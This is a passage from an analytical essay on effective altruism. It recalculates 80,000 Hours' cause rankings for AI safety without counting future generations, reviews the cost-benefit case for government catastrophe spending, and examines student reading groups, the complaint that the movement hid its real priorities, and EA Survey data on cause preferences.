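Smoking allows a more direct test, because 80,000 Hours measured its harm in years of healthy life. *Smoking in the developing world*, an undated profile that uses figures from about 2013 to 2015, puts the harm at around 100 million healthy years annually, which scores 12 points for scale. AI scores between 11 and 12 for scale if only present people count, so on that view the two problems are about equally large.

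AI stays ahead because it is more neglected. Anti-smoking work received $100 million to $1 billion a year, which gave it a neglectedness score of 4 to 6, compared with 8 for AI. At the middle of that range, smoking would match AI only if doubling the effort solved roughly 15% to 25% of the problem. 80,000 Hours thought progress on smoking was quite hard compared with its other priorities, mainly because of political opposition. It also listed as an argument against working on smoking that better health may have little effect on the long-term direction of civilisation, but that argument does not apply on a present-people view.

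Factory farming comes closer to AI. 80,000 Hours later gave the two similar scores for neglectedness and solvability, but rated the scale of AI 100 to 1,000 times higher, a gap of four to six points. Subtracting three to four points to exclude future generations leaves AI anywhere from tied with factory farming to about three points ahead.

80,000 Hours had scored factory farming partly by how much ending it would improve the future, so this comparison isn't quite right either. It makes more sense to score the animals' own suffering. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that well over 100 billion animals live in factory farms. It suggests that a reader might put present-day humans first if an animal's wellbeing counts for less than some threshold between 0.01% and 1% of a person's.

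Suppose that a year in a factory farm is as bad for an animal as losing a year of good life. If a farmed animal counts for 0.01% as much as a person, ending factory farming is worth 10 million QALYs a year, or 10 points. At 1%, it is worth a billion, or 14 points. By this time 80,000 Hours put the risk from AI at 10%, which gives AI a scale score between 12 and 13 if only present people count. Factory farming scores higher than AI if a farmed animal counts for more than about one five-hundredth of a person. The ranking therefore depends on how much a farmed animal counts, which the scoring framework can't determine.

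Someone who uses this result to put factory farming first also has to explain which animals count. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the effective altruism forum, pointed out that farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years. Hardly any of the animals that benefit from a reform are usually alive when the campaign for it starts. If only beings alive today count, there is almost no case for prioritizing factory farming. It is hard to justify counting chickens hatched in 2040 but excluding children born that year.

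Personal fit could matter as much as whether future generations are counted. 80,000 Hours let readers add up to four points for a problem that suited them exceptionally well, and AI loses about four points when future generations are left out.

### Which guesses matter most

The table below varies one assumption at a time. The starting point is AI's present-people score, with the danger spread evenly over a century.

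| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Change in AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | About 3% | 1% or 10% | One point down or up |
| Risk removed by doubling the effort | 1% | 0.1% or 10% | Two points down or up |
| Yearly spending on AI safety | $10 million | $100 million | Two points down |
| How long the benefits of solving a rival problem last | 30 years | 10 or 100 years | One point up or down |
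| Date of the catastrophe | Any time this century | In 10 years | About one point up |

Varying the risk across Wiblin's whole range, from 1% to 10%, changes the score by only one point either way. The solvability guess matters more. 80,000 Hours described solvability as usually the hardest factor to score, because it means predicting future progress, and its 1% figure for AI's solvability was a judgement with no derivation behind it. Dropping future generations lowers AI's score by three to four points, while correcting a solvability guess that was ten times too high would lower it by two.

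Lewis's estimate shows how much the result depends on this guess. It starts with 7.6 billion people who each have 32.5 years left, and a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century. Lewis then assumes, following Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on pandemics, that spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that risk. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, saving a year of life costs $9,200 on average, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis concludes that this is worse value than the best global health work but better value than extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

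Wiblin expected another $10 million a year to remove 1% of the risk, while Lewis expected this to take $1 billion. That hundredfold difference in cost changes the score by four points, as much as leaving out future generations does, so two people who agree completely about ethics could still disagree about whether AI ranks above malaria.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses 80,000 Hours' more optimistic assumption. If another $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk, it saves 8 million lives on average for $3 billion, or $375 each. The post compares this with $4,500 for a life saved through global health and the equivalent of $450 for animal welfare. Its author was unsure whether 80,000 Hours' 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point. The post assumes a hundredth; a full percentage point would make AI work ten times cheaper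 per life saved.

The author considered all these figures too rough to separate the leading problems, and concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people. Two replies would strengthen that conclusion. One commenter noted that the calculation ignores that people alive today will die over the century. Another, who had written about the question in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, argued that the first billion dollars might be very well spent, but that the world will probably spend tens of billions, by which point diminishing returns might make each dollar achieve 10 to 100 times less.

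The same commenter had calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save present lives more cheaply than the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving opportunities. He thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost $100 billion or more. He concluded that existential risk is a contender for first place on present lives alone, and that ranking it clearly first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. A factor of 10 to 100 is worth two to four points on 80,000 Hours' scale, close to what AI loses in the recalculation.

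If future generations were not counted, AI would not have had a clear lead in the ranking, and it would have placed above factory farming only if animals count for very little. It would probably still have placed above health in developing countries, provided the solvability guess was roughly right.

### The case for government spending

The best-developed argument for preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today is about government spending. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that longtermism has only a limited role in the case for this spending. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, so the paper and the rankings come from the same circle of people.

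Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe in a hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next ten years is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

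They then propose US measures including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population just under 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if a catastrophe happened, so the cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

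About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

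The weakest number is the estimated cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match what is known about this one, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they have no data on how much any of the measures would reduce the risk. They also say a full defence would need more detail than they had room for.

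A government that will pay $7 million to save a life also uses a very different standard from a donor who can save one for $4,500. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1,500, or more than six points on 80,000 Hours' scale. The forum post on prioritising existential risks raised this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. It argued that people choosing where to give or work should compare a project with the best alternatives anywhere in the world.

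By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a cut of 0.1 points would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the cost per life falls to $16,000. Either would be excellent value for a government, but malaria nets save lives for much less. AI work might do better than the package as a whole, since it accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. If it produced half of the smaller cut, it would save lives for about $4,000 each, roughly the same as the nets. That half is only an illustration, because Shulman and Thornley don't divide the benefit between the measures.

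Shulman and Thornley have a further reason for keeping longtermism out of government policy, which is that voters would reject the sacrifices it could demand. If future generations never existing would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice by the living. A longtermist can answer that caring equally about people in every century does not mean accepting unlimited sacrifices, any more than caring equally about foreigners does. The objection applies to one demanding form of longtermism, although that form gives the largest estimates of the value of reducing the risk.

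Leaving out future generations also changes the order of the catastrophes, because extinction is then only slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, as *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* notes. Nuclear war gains the most. Ord put the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects this century at 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI, which gives AI a four-point lead on scale. If we count deaths instead, a 5% chance of nuclear war killing 5 billion people compares with a 10% chance of AI killing 8 billion, and AI's lead shrinks to one point.

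Refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild are at the other extreme. They would save hardly anyone alive today but might preserve humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as much as citizens wanted to pay out of concern for later generations. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

### Comparing the result with 2014 and 2026

In 2014, 80,000 Hours expected catastrophic risks to drop out of the top five for readers who gave the future less weight, but on the 2017 scores AI stays ahead of health. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. In 2014, 80,000 Hours marked causes from about 1 to 5, relative to one another. Catastrophic risks had 11 marks in total, while factory farming and global health had 10 each. Taking two marks off catastrophic risks for importance would have put them behind both, and behind research policy too.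 The marks were never meant for exact sums, but they show how narrow the lead was. By 2016 the lead over health had become a factor of more than a thousand, so it would take a far larger deduction to erase it.

The staff had also changed their minds about the facts. In 2014 they gave catastrophic risks the joint lowest score for tractability because they were so unsure which measures would work. By 2017 they were scoring AI separately. They put its risk as high as 10% and guessed that another $10 million a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth.

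The case for working on AI safety to protect people alive today has not obviously become stronger since 2017. Hilton's 10% risk estimate adds one point to the 2017 score, and assuming a catastrophe ten years away adds nearly another, because most people alive today would still be alive then. But Qureshi's estimate that a few thousand people work on the main risks, up from fewer than 100 in 2017, subtracts about three points. If doubling the effort would still remove only 1% of the risk, AI scores about a point lower in 2026 than in 2017 for someone who counts only people alive today. A higher score would require that AI safety has become more solvable or that the risk is well above 10%.

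## What student groups taught, and the complaint that the real priority was hidden

Students who joined an effective altruism group in these years were more likely to encounter the case for working on AI safety in a reading course, a few weeks after the case for malaria nets, than in 80,000 Hours' scores, which they probably never worked through. Some members came to think that the groups used malaria nets to attract students and hid that their real priority was AI.

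### How a group worked

The groups started small. Ben Kuhn, an early co-president of Harvard's group, wrote in 2014 that the students he was recruiting had thought it crazy to try to maximise the good one does. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* includes his remark along with that of a student who, by 2023, was calling the movement "a huge trend on campus".

Organisers found people through stalls, mailing lists and free food, and gave away books such as *The Precipice*. The main activity was an introductory course, usually called a fellowship. Harvard College Effective Altruism still runs one, the Arete Fellowship. Students apply, then meet for two hours a week over seven weeks, in groups of five to eight with one or two discussion leaders. They spend about half of each meeting reading and the rest talking. The Harvard organisation also offers social events,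 career coaching and introductions to people in relevant jobs.

Other universities copied Harvard's curriculum. In Whitaker's *A semester long course in EA*, one of the two heads of Brown University's group described how they were turning it into a for-credit course, which ran in spring 2020.

The small groups suited the Centre for Effective Altruism's recruitment strategy. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) collects many of the movement's planning documents. In one, the Centre pictured supporters as concentric circles, with a large audience on the outside and a small core of people who had built their careers around the movement's ideas. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who then worked there, argued that mass media garbled those ideas and that people change their minds more readily in person. He wanted recruiters to approach fewer people and talk to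 them one to one. By 2018 the Centre was concentrating on people who already contributed to the movement and might take up full-time work on its priorities.

Students who finished the introductory course could go on to a retreat, a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser or a more specialised course. At Harvard they could take *The Precipice Fellowship*, Harvard Effective Altruism's seven-week course on Ord's book and related reading. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes an eight-week alternative with weekly 90-minute discussions. The Global Challenges Project paid students' expenses at three-day workshops on existential risk. Some universities also had groups and courses that dealt only with AI.

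### One course, week by week

The autumn 2021 reading list for Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship* gives a reading time for almost every text. The table shows the total time for each week's required reading and viewing, with videos played at normal speed.

| Week | Subject | Main required texts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poverty and hard choices | Ord on global poverty; the introduction to MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* | 70 |
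| 2 | Cost-effectiveness | Three more chapters of *Doing Good Better*; an essay on spending in global health | 85 |
| 3 | Animals | The first chapter of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*; part of his *The Expanding Circle* | 60, plus a film |
| 4 | Longtermism | A talk by MacAskill; the opening of *The Precipice* | 90 |
| 5 | Existential risk | *The Precipice* on existential risk and on pandemics; a Vox article on AI | 70 |
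| 6 | Criticisms | Hilary Greaves on cluelessness; Amia Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better* | 60 |
| 7 | Choosing a cause | Two 80,000 Hours articles; a talk on finding the best opportunities | 106 |
| 8 | Careers | An 80,000 Hours career guide | 64 |

The recommended reading for the first week included the philosopher Peter Singer's best-known argument. Almost anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond. Singer sees no good reason to do less for a child dying far away, if donating the price of the shoes would save them.

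In the second week, students estimated their lifetime income and worked out what donating a tenth of it to charities recommended by GiveWell would achieve. The organisers said that saving a life through GiveWell's top charity cost $3,000 to $5,000, and promised to give $100 to whichever charity won the group's vote.

The third week applied the same reasoning to animals. Students also wrote two letters as an exercise. The first explained to an imaginary friend in the past why something the friend took part in, such as slavery, was wrong. The second came from a future self, hundreds of years away, and pointed out a wrong that people commit today without noticing. So students imagined how the present might look to later generations a week before they read about longtermism.

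The organisers introduced longtermism as the answer to a weakness in the course so far. They wrote that cost-effectiveness estimates mostly cover short-run effects, and that critics had attacked the movement for relying on these estimates. The main texts were MacAskill's and Ord's, along with an 80,000 Hours article on why longtermism is hard to live by.

The organisers opened the fifth week by writing that, "as a consequence of the force of longtermist arguments", some people in the movement think protecting humanity from extinction should be among the top priorities. AI came up here as one of several risks. The only required text specifically about it was the Vox article, which they expected to take ten minutes, compared with 25 minutes for pandemics. Ord's pages on AI were in the optional list at the end.

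The required material took about ten hours over the eight weeks, so AI's share was under 2%. The two weeks on longtermism and existential risk took two hours and forty minutes, slightly more than the two on poverty and cost-effectiveness. Students who did only the required reading learned far more about why the future matters than about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

The following week they read the critics. Greaves, a philosopher, discussed how little anyone knows about the distant effects of their actions. Srinivasan, also a philosopher, wrote a review called "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" that criticised the movement for ignoring political power. The review took longer to read than the article in favour of taking AI seriously. "Pascal's Mugging" questioned whether people should act on tiny chances of preventing enormous disasters. The organisers mentioned in that week's introduction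 that many people in the movement now prioritised longtermism.

The course ended with choosing a cause and a career, taught largely through 80,000 Hours material. One required article was its framework for comparing problems, which included a longtermist measure of scale. In the last exercise, students picked three problems and three careers. The organisers suggested asking the discussion leader for people to talk to, and told students it was fine to decide the movement wasn't for them.

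Other groups varied the texts, but the order was common. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism in Theory and Practice*, a university syllabus on the funder's website, has two weeks on the global poor, two on animals and two on future generations and existential risk, followed by a guest lecture from Singer and a week of criticisms.

### What outsiders found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined four of its activities: online community-building (including career advice), forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk were foundational to the field. In their account, recruitment and research support each other, partly because the research papers appear on the same web forums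 that attract newcomers.

The researchers open with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group and reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of very capable AI. Discussions of how to do the most good then persuade her to work on risks from AI. They say this closely resembles a path real people take.

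If it does, longtermism is only part of the explanation. The student cares about the ethics of AI before she joins, and she is looking for like-minded company. An idea can also be foundational to a field without being the reason most people entered it. The study describes how the community works from the inside and doesn't compare its members with people who came to AI safety some other way.

The best-known press report is Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post article about Stanford, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023) records the original subtitle, which referred to a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students to fight killer AI.

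Tiku wrote about Gabriel Mukobi, who graduated from Stanford in 2023. Mukobi cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI might wipe out humanity. Then he joined the university's effective altruism club. By 2022, AI was improving so quickly that the warnings seemed prescient, and that summer he announced his own group, Stanford AI Alignment.

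His announcement included a drawing of a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil. He would "funnel" the most promising of them up through the roots into the trunk. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he planned to prioritize students and avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share its concerns. In September he emailed student mailing lists to advertise a seminar on AI safety. He wrote about human extinction and a world without disease, and offered free bubble tea, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

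So Mukobi came to AI through a student group that had first attracted him, or at least kept him, through his concern for animals. That fits the usual order of the syllabus. But Tiku gives the technology's progress as a reason Mukobi took the warnings seriously, and doesn't record what he thought of longtermism.

Tiku also found many incentives that had little to do with any argument. Members got free books, travel and shared workspaces. Under a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, with more for health insurance and group expenses. Some students were already worried about AI. Paul Edwards, who helped develop a Stanford class on human extinction in 2018, expected students to ask about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but found that several were more concerned about AI becoming as smart as people and destroying them.

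These two accounts overlap a little, since Shazeda Ahmed was among the experts Tiku quoted. Both describe a close community with its own reading material and forums. Edwards told Tiku that the forums worked like peer review that bypassed academia.

### The complaint

*The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity* (Plant, 2017) gave the complaint its best-known name. Plant wrote that the movement advertised itself as a way to help the world's poor, while many of its members thought the far future, and AI in particular, mattered more. The mismatch might have been accidental, since many early members came to the movement through Singer's essay on famine and changed their minds later, or it might have been a tactic, since poverty is easier to explain to strangers than AI.

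Either way, Plant thought it would damage trust. He imagined someone who joins because an outreach officer talked to them about poverty, gets heavily involved, and then discovers that the officer's real priority is something else. That person would reasonably start to doubt the officer, and perhaps others in the movement too.

Plant suggested that organisations doing outreach should say openly what they thought was most important, and also present the priorities that follow from other moral views. 80,000 Hours had become much more open about putting AI and the far future first, but Plant thought its ranking made sense only for people who accepted a particular theory of value.

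Todd replied the same day. He agreed that people who talk about poverty while supporting other causes were "a big problem", but said 80,000 Hours had stopped doing this in 2014, when it published its list of causes. He also said that materials take a long time to rewrite and that readers take years to catch up. Plant added a correction to his post.

In the same reply, Todd estimated how AI would rank if future generations didn't count. He assumed a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, and a 10% chance of disaster if it did. That gives 75 million expected deaths, or one to two million a year. AI's scale score would fall from 15 to 12, and Todd thought it would still be among the top causes. This was a rough estimate in a forum comment, but the three-point drop is close to the drop of three to four points in the recalculation from 80,000 Hours'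 tables. So by mid-2017, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours had a case for AI that didn't rely on longtermism, and was using it to answer the charge that the ranking depended on one moral theory.

Gleiberman's paper makes the complaint at greater length and more harshly. For four years she watched the movement's online spaces without taking part, and she collected more than 12,000 texts. The paper draws on 4,836 of them, about a quarter from three forums. She argues that the movement has always had two messages, one about global poverty for the public and new recruits, and one about AI and existential risk for committed members.

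In her account, vague phrases like "doing good" let both groups think they were in the same movement. For new audiences, impartiality meant that a child's country didn't matter, while for more committed ones it meant that the century a person lived in didn't matter. Because the words stayed the same, someone who had accepted the public meaning could move gradually to the other.

Her best evidence is what some members wrote to each other. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that the project about to become 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge to donate part of their income, replied under a pseudonym that this was exactly right, and that the project should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer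 on AI risk, argued that only sending money to Africa could serve as the movement's public face, because everyone could see at once that it was good.

Some people who arrived through that public face were uneasy about it. Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and found at a conference that the core members mostly put the far future first. He agreed with them, but later wrote that the arrangement felt like "a conspiracy or a church", a description he admitted was somewhat exaggerated.

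This is good evidence that a few influential people wanted to lead with poverty for tactical reasons, but weaker evidence about how many newcomers felt misled. Gleiberman chose her quotations by theme and didn't count how common each view was. She also decided against interviewing members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other. Every text she used was on the public internet, so the priority was hidden only in the sense that recruiters chose to emphasise other causes. That emphasis still matters, because a first-year student at a stall would not have been reading old philosophy forums.

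In *Our mistakes*, last updated in early 2023, 80,000 Hours further complicates the complaint by admitting that it misled its most engaged readers in the other direction. From about 2017 to 2019, it gave them the impression that it cared about AI almost to the exclusion of other longtermist problems. In early 2020, a staff member informally polled several committed members of the movement and then asked colleagues for their real views. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other longtermist work, than it did.

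The staff responded by giving more space to other problems and releasing the podcast interview with Garfinkel. By July 2022, they wrote that their recent articles had more likely understated how highly they ranked AI safety. Within about five years, 80,000 Hours thought it had given AI safety both too much emphasis and too little. That looks more like an organisation that struggled to get its emphasis right than one that planned to hide its views, though the poll was small and covered only people who already knew the organisation well.

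### The replies

One defence of the usual order is that it starts with the easiest part of the argument, as teachers normally do. Many people find it easy to accept that a child's country doesn't affect how much the child matters, but need more persuasion to extend that thought to another species or to someone who won't be born for a thousand years. The order also roughly matches the path that many early members took.

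This is a fair account of why a course on effective altruism covers poverty before longtermism. It doesn't explain why a student who wants to understand existential risk should begin with malaria, and the specialist courses show that organisers could start with the risks. It also doesn't resolve the complaint about motive, because an order that makes sense for teaching can also help lead students towards a conclusion the teacher has already reached.

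Another reply is that the rankings, which put AI first, were public. The Swarthmore organisers linked to 80,000 Hours' list in the recommended reading for week two, right after the malaria charities, so a curious student could have found the movement's most prominent priority three weeks before the course reached it.

Some students found the ranking and argued with it. In May 2020 Sadoff, a Harvard undergraduate, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that AI should no longer be a primary cause, and the university's effective altruism group published the essay on its website. Sadoff went through 80,000 Hours' scores one by one, objecting that the estimated chance of catastrophe, up to 10%, had no source and that spending on AI development was a poor guide to how much safety work the world needed. Sadoff also objected that doubling the effort would cut the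 risk by only 1%, and called this negligible.

The complaint about sources is a good one and also applies to the solvability guess. The last objection is weaker, since even 1% of such a large risk comes to millions of lives. But Sadoff was mainly concerned about people who were already suffering, and ended the essay by suggesting that 80,000 Hours might add the apocalypses caused by chemtrails and 5G to its ranking. We can't tell from one essay how common this view was, but the group did publish a student who knew the ranking and rejected it completely.

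Many members also kept their original priorities. One commenter on Plant's post pointed out that global poverty was the most popular cause in the movement's surveys of 2014, 2015 and 2017. On that evidence, the poverty-focused materials accurately reflected the members' priorities, even if not the leaders'. A staff member at Giving What We Can made a similar point about its members, most of whom cared mainly about global health. Plant answered that this left two of the movement's main organisations emphasising different causes, which might confuse both new and old members.

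Gleiberman quotes several people who moved to longtermism and didn't mind how they had got there. One had come for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept the arguments about existential risk, but "never felt duped". Another called the more familiar causes an "on-ramp". But these people stayed, and anyone who felt tricked and left had less reason to write about it on the forum.

By 2019 some organisers were trying to prevent the problem. A guide for local groups still said poverty and animals were easier to start with, but warned that mentioning only those causes could mislead people. A newcomer who joined because of poverty might find an event mostly about speculative research, which would feel like a "bait and switch". The guide advised groups to mention AI as well. The Swarthmore course did so openly two years later.

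The charge of concealment therefore best fits the first half of the 2010s, when some leading members favoured a public message about poverty. It fits less well after that and is hard to make now. When 80,000 Hours turned to AI in 2025, *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* objected to the lack of warning or consultation. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street, reported on the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club. Its subtitle refers to students determined to rescue humanity from AI.

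### From a reading list to a career

The syllabuses show that students heard the longtermist argument, usually before the case for prioritising AI. The organisers at Swarthmore also presented concern about extinction as a consequence of longtermism. This reading is what we would expect if longtermism drew people into AI safety through student groups.

But the same reading list is also consistent with other explanations. A student could be unmoved by the talk on future generations in week four and then be alarmed by the article on AI in week five. Another might have found both unconvincing, enjoyed the company and changed their mind a year later when a friend took a job in the field. A reading list also shows only what organisers assigned, and students don't always do the reading. At Harvard the participants did most of the talking, so a remark from another participant may have persuaded someone.

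The students were also self-selected. They had applied to spend seven or eight weeks discussing how to do good, and some, like those in Edwards's class, may already have been worried about AI. A group could send many people into AI safety mainly because it attracted those who were likely to go anyway.

A useful study would compare similar groups that taught the same course with and without the longtermist week, and follow their members for several years. Mukobi's seminar gives a rough hint of what such a study might find. By mid-2023, about a hundred students had completed his group's discussions of AI alignment, which he had first advertised without mentioning longtermism.

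## Community surveys and 80,000 Hours' own counts of career changes

Reading lists and attendance figures do not show whether anyone took a job. Two larger sets of data show a little more. In the EA Survey, the research group Rethink Priorities asks members of the effective altruism community how they joined and which causes they favour. 80,000 Hours has kept its own count of people who say it changed their careers. Both cover thousands of people, but in little depth.

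### Who answers the EA Survey

The survey is not a random sample, because people find it through links shared by organisations and other members. Many respondents therefore come through groups that promote it heavily. In 2020 about 2,200 people took part, and a quarter of them came through a link from 80,000 Hours, the largest single source.

That is awkward because 80,000 Hours also ranked high in the results. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 12.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts at 16.3%. 80,000 Hours was also the factor respondents most often called important to their getting involved, chosen by 50.7%. Respondents could choose several factors and chose about three on average.

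Rethink Priorities checked for recruitment bias by excluding respondents who came through the 80,000 Hours link. The share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell to about 8%, and the share who called it important fell to about 45%, still the highest of any factor. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the people who used the link called 80,000 Hours important. The check overcorrects, since people whom 80,000 Hours brought into the movement are more likely to read its newsletter and see the link. The true figures for the community probably lie between those with and without these respondents.

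The figures for newcomers vary more. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) cited survey results in which 25% of the people who joined that year had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016. Among those who joined in 2020, the share was 16.5%, and another 15.2% had first heard of it through podcasts, most often Sam Harris's. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey called 80,000 Hours important to their getting involved. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% mentioned it, and only personal connections were mentioned more often.

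80,000 Hours has been one of the main ways into effective altruism for years. The survey is a weaker guide to AI safety because it misses people in the field who don't think of themselves as effective altruists and includes thousands who have never considered working on AI. It also misses most people who joined the movement and left. Open Philanthropy has separately surveyed people closer to the field, by invitation.

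### The rise of AI since 2015

Respondents in every wave since 2015 have rated causes on a scale from 1 (should get no resources) to 5 (should be the top priority). The table shows the results for AI and global poverty beside the answers to questions about longtermism.

| Survey | AI risk and global poverty | Support for longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Poverty clearly first | |
| 2019 | Poverty falling, AI rising | 40.8% chose the long-term future from a short list of broad causes |
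| 2020 | Poverty first, AI level with cause prioritisation in second place | 68.5% agreed, 17.7% disagreed |
| 2022 | Poverty and AI highest, about equal | 46% agreed, 37% disagreed (new wording) |
| 2024 | AI and poverty level at the top | Very slightly lower than in 2022 |

In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 35% of respondents made AI the top priority and 30% chose global health and poverty. About 70% rated each of these two causes at or near the top. About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024, compared with around 3,000 in 2022.

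The average rating effective altruists give AI can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people answer a survey, and half rate AI at 5 and half at 3. The average is 4. If 20 of those who gave it a 3 lose interest in the movement and skip the next survey, and everyone else answers as before, the average rises to 4.25. New members who already care about AI would also raise the average.

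Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020* post on causes warns about this. A commenter said they knew many people who had drifted away because the movement talked so much about the far future. Moss agreed that this could explain part of the pattern. In the 2019 survey, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest.

People who describe themselves as heavily involved rate AI higher than others do, and their share of respondents grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. This is one measurable change in the sample, but it can't account for much by itself. Even if they rated AI a full point higher than everyone else, an 11-percentage-point increase in their share would raise the average rating by only 0.11. Moss noted in a discussion of the 2022 results that support for AI also grew among less involved respondents over the same years.

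Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* also provides direct evidence that some people switched causes. In it, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. So nearly a quarter of all respondents had moved towards longtermist causes after they joined, which roughly fits the usual order of the student courses. These figures rely on people's memory of their earlier views and leave out anyone who heard the same arguments and quit.

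### Do longtermists rank AI higher?

In 2022 the EA Survey began asking whether the effect of people's actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Opinion was divided, with more people somewhat agreeing or somewhat disagreeing than choosing the middle option. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* compared the answers with a score for how much each person favoured AI and other existential risks over global poverty and mental health.

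The correlation between agreement with longtermism and the score was 0.457, which Moss considered strong for a single survey question. Agreement with longtermism therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the score. Comfort with backing projects that have a low chance of a very large benefit predicted the score about as well. Two people who care equally about future generations may therefore still disagree about AI because one of them is less comfortable with a low chance of success.

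In the 2024 results, too, people who accepted longtermism, tolerated risk, or expected most of the value in the future to come from digital minds tended to rate AI higher. Pedersen and Moss found no strong link between these ideas and ratings of biosecurity or nuclear security, which is odd if people care about extinction because of longtermism. Perhaps having just lived through a pandemic made people worry about the next one, whatever they thought of longtermism. People may also pick up longtermism and concern about AI together, from the same friends and reading.

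A commenter on the 2024 results asked why anyone would still treat AI as a longtermist cause when so many people expected the danger within ten years. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI highly gave longtermist work almost twice as large a share when asked to divide up the movement's resources. But that category was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone afraid of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would sensibly favour it too.

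The figures limit how much of AI's support can depend on longtermism. If about 70% of respondents rated AI at or near the top in 2024, and no more than about 46% accepted longtermism, then at least a fifth of respondents rated AI at or near the top without accepting longtermism. The 35% who made AI their single top priority could still all be longtermists.

Between 2022 and 2024, ratings of AI rose while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The drop is too small to matter much, but it means that the recent growth in concern about AI did not come from a growing belief in longtermism. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely explanation.

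A smaller survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024, asked what had first drawn them to effective altruism. Most said the movement's general principles mattered more than its specific causes. When asked whether they would have joined if the movement had largely ignored the causes they cared about most, 57% said they at least probably would have, and 32% thought it more likely that they wouldn't have. This suggests that abstract ideas attract these people. But these were the ideas of effective altruism as a whole, and someone who accepts all of them could still choose to work on a cause such as malaria.

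Rethink Priorities reported the 2020 results on recruitment and on causes in separate posts, and neither shows whether people who came through 80,000 Hours were more longtermist or more worried about AI than other members. They may well have been, given what the website was publishing, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

### How 80,000 Hours counted plan changes

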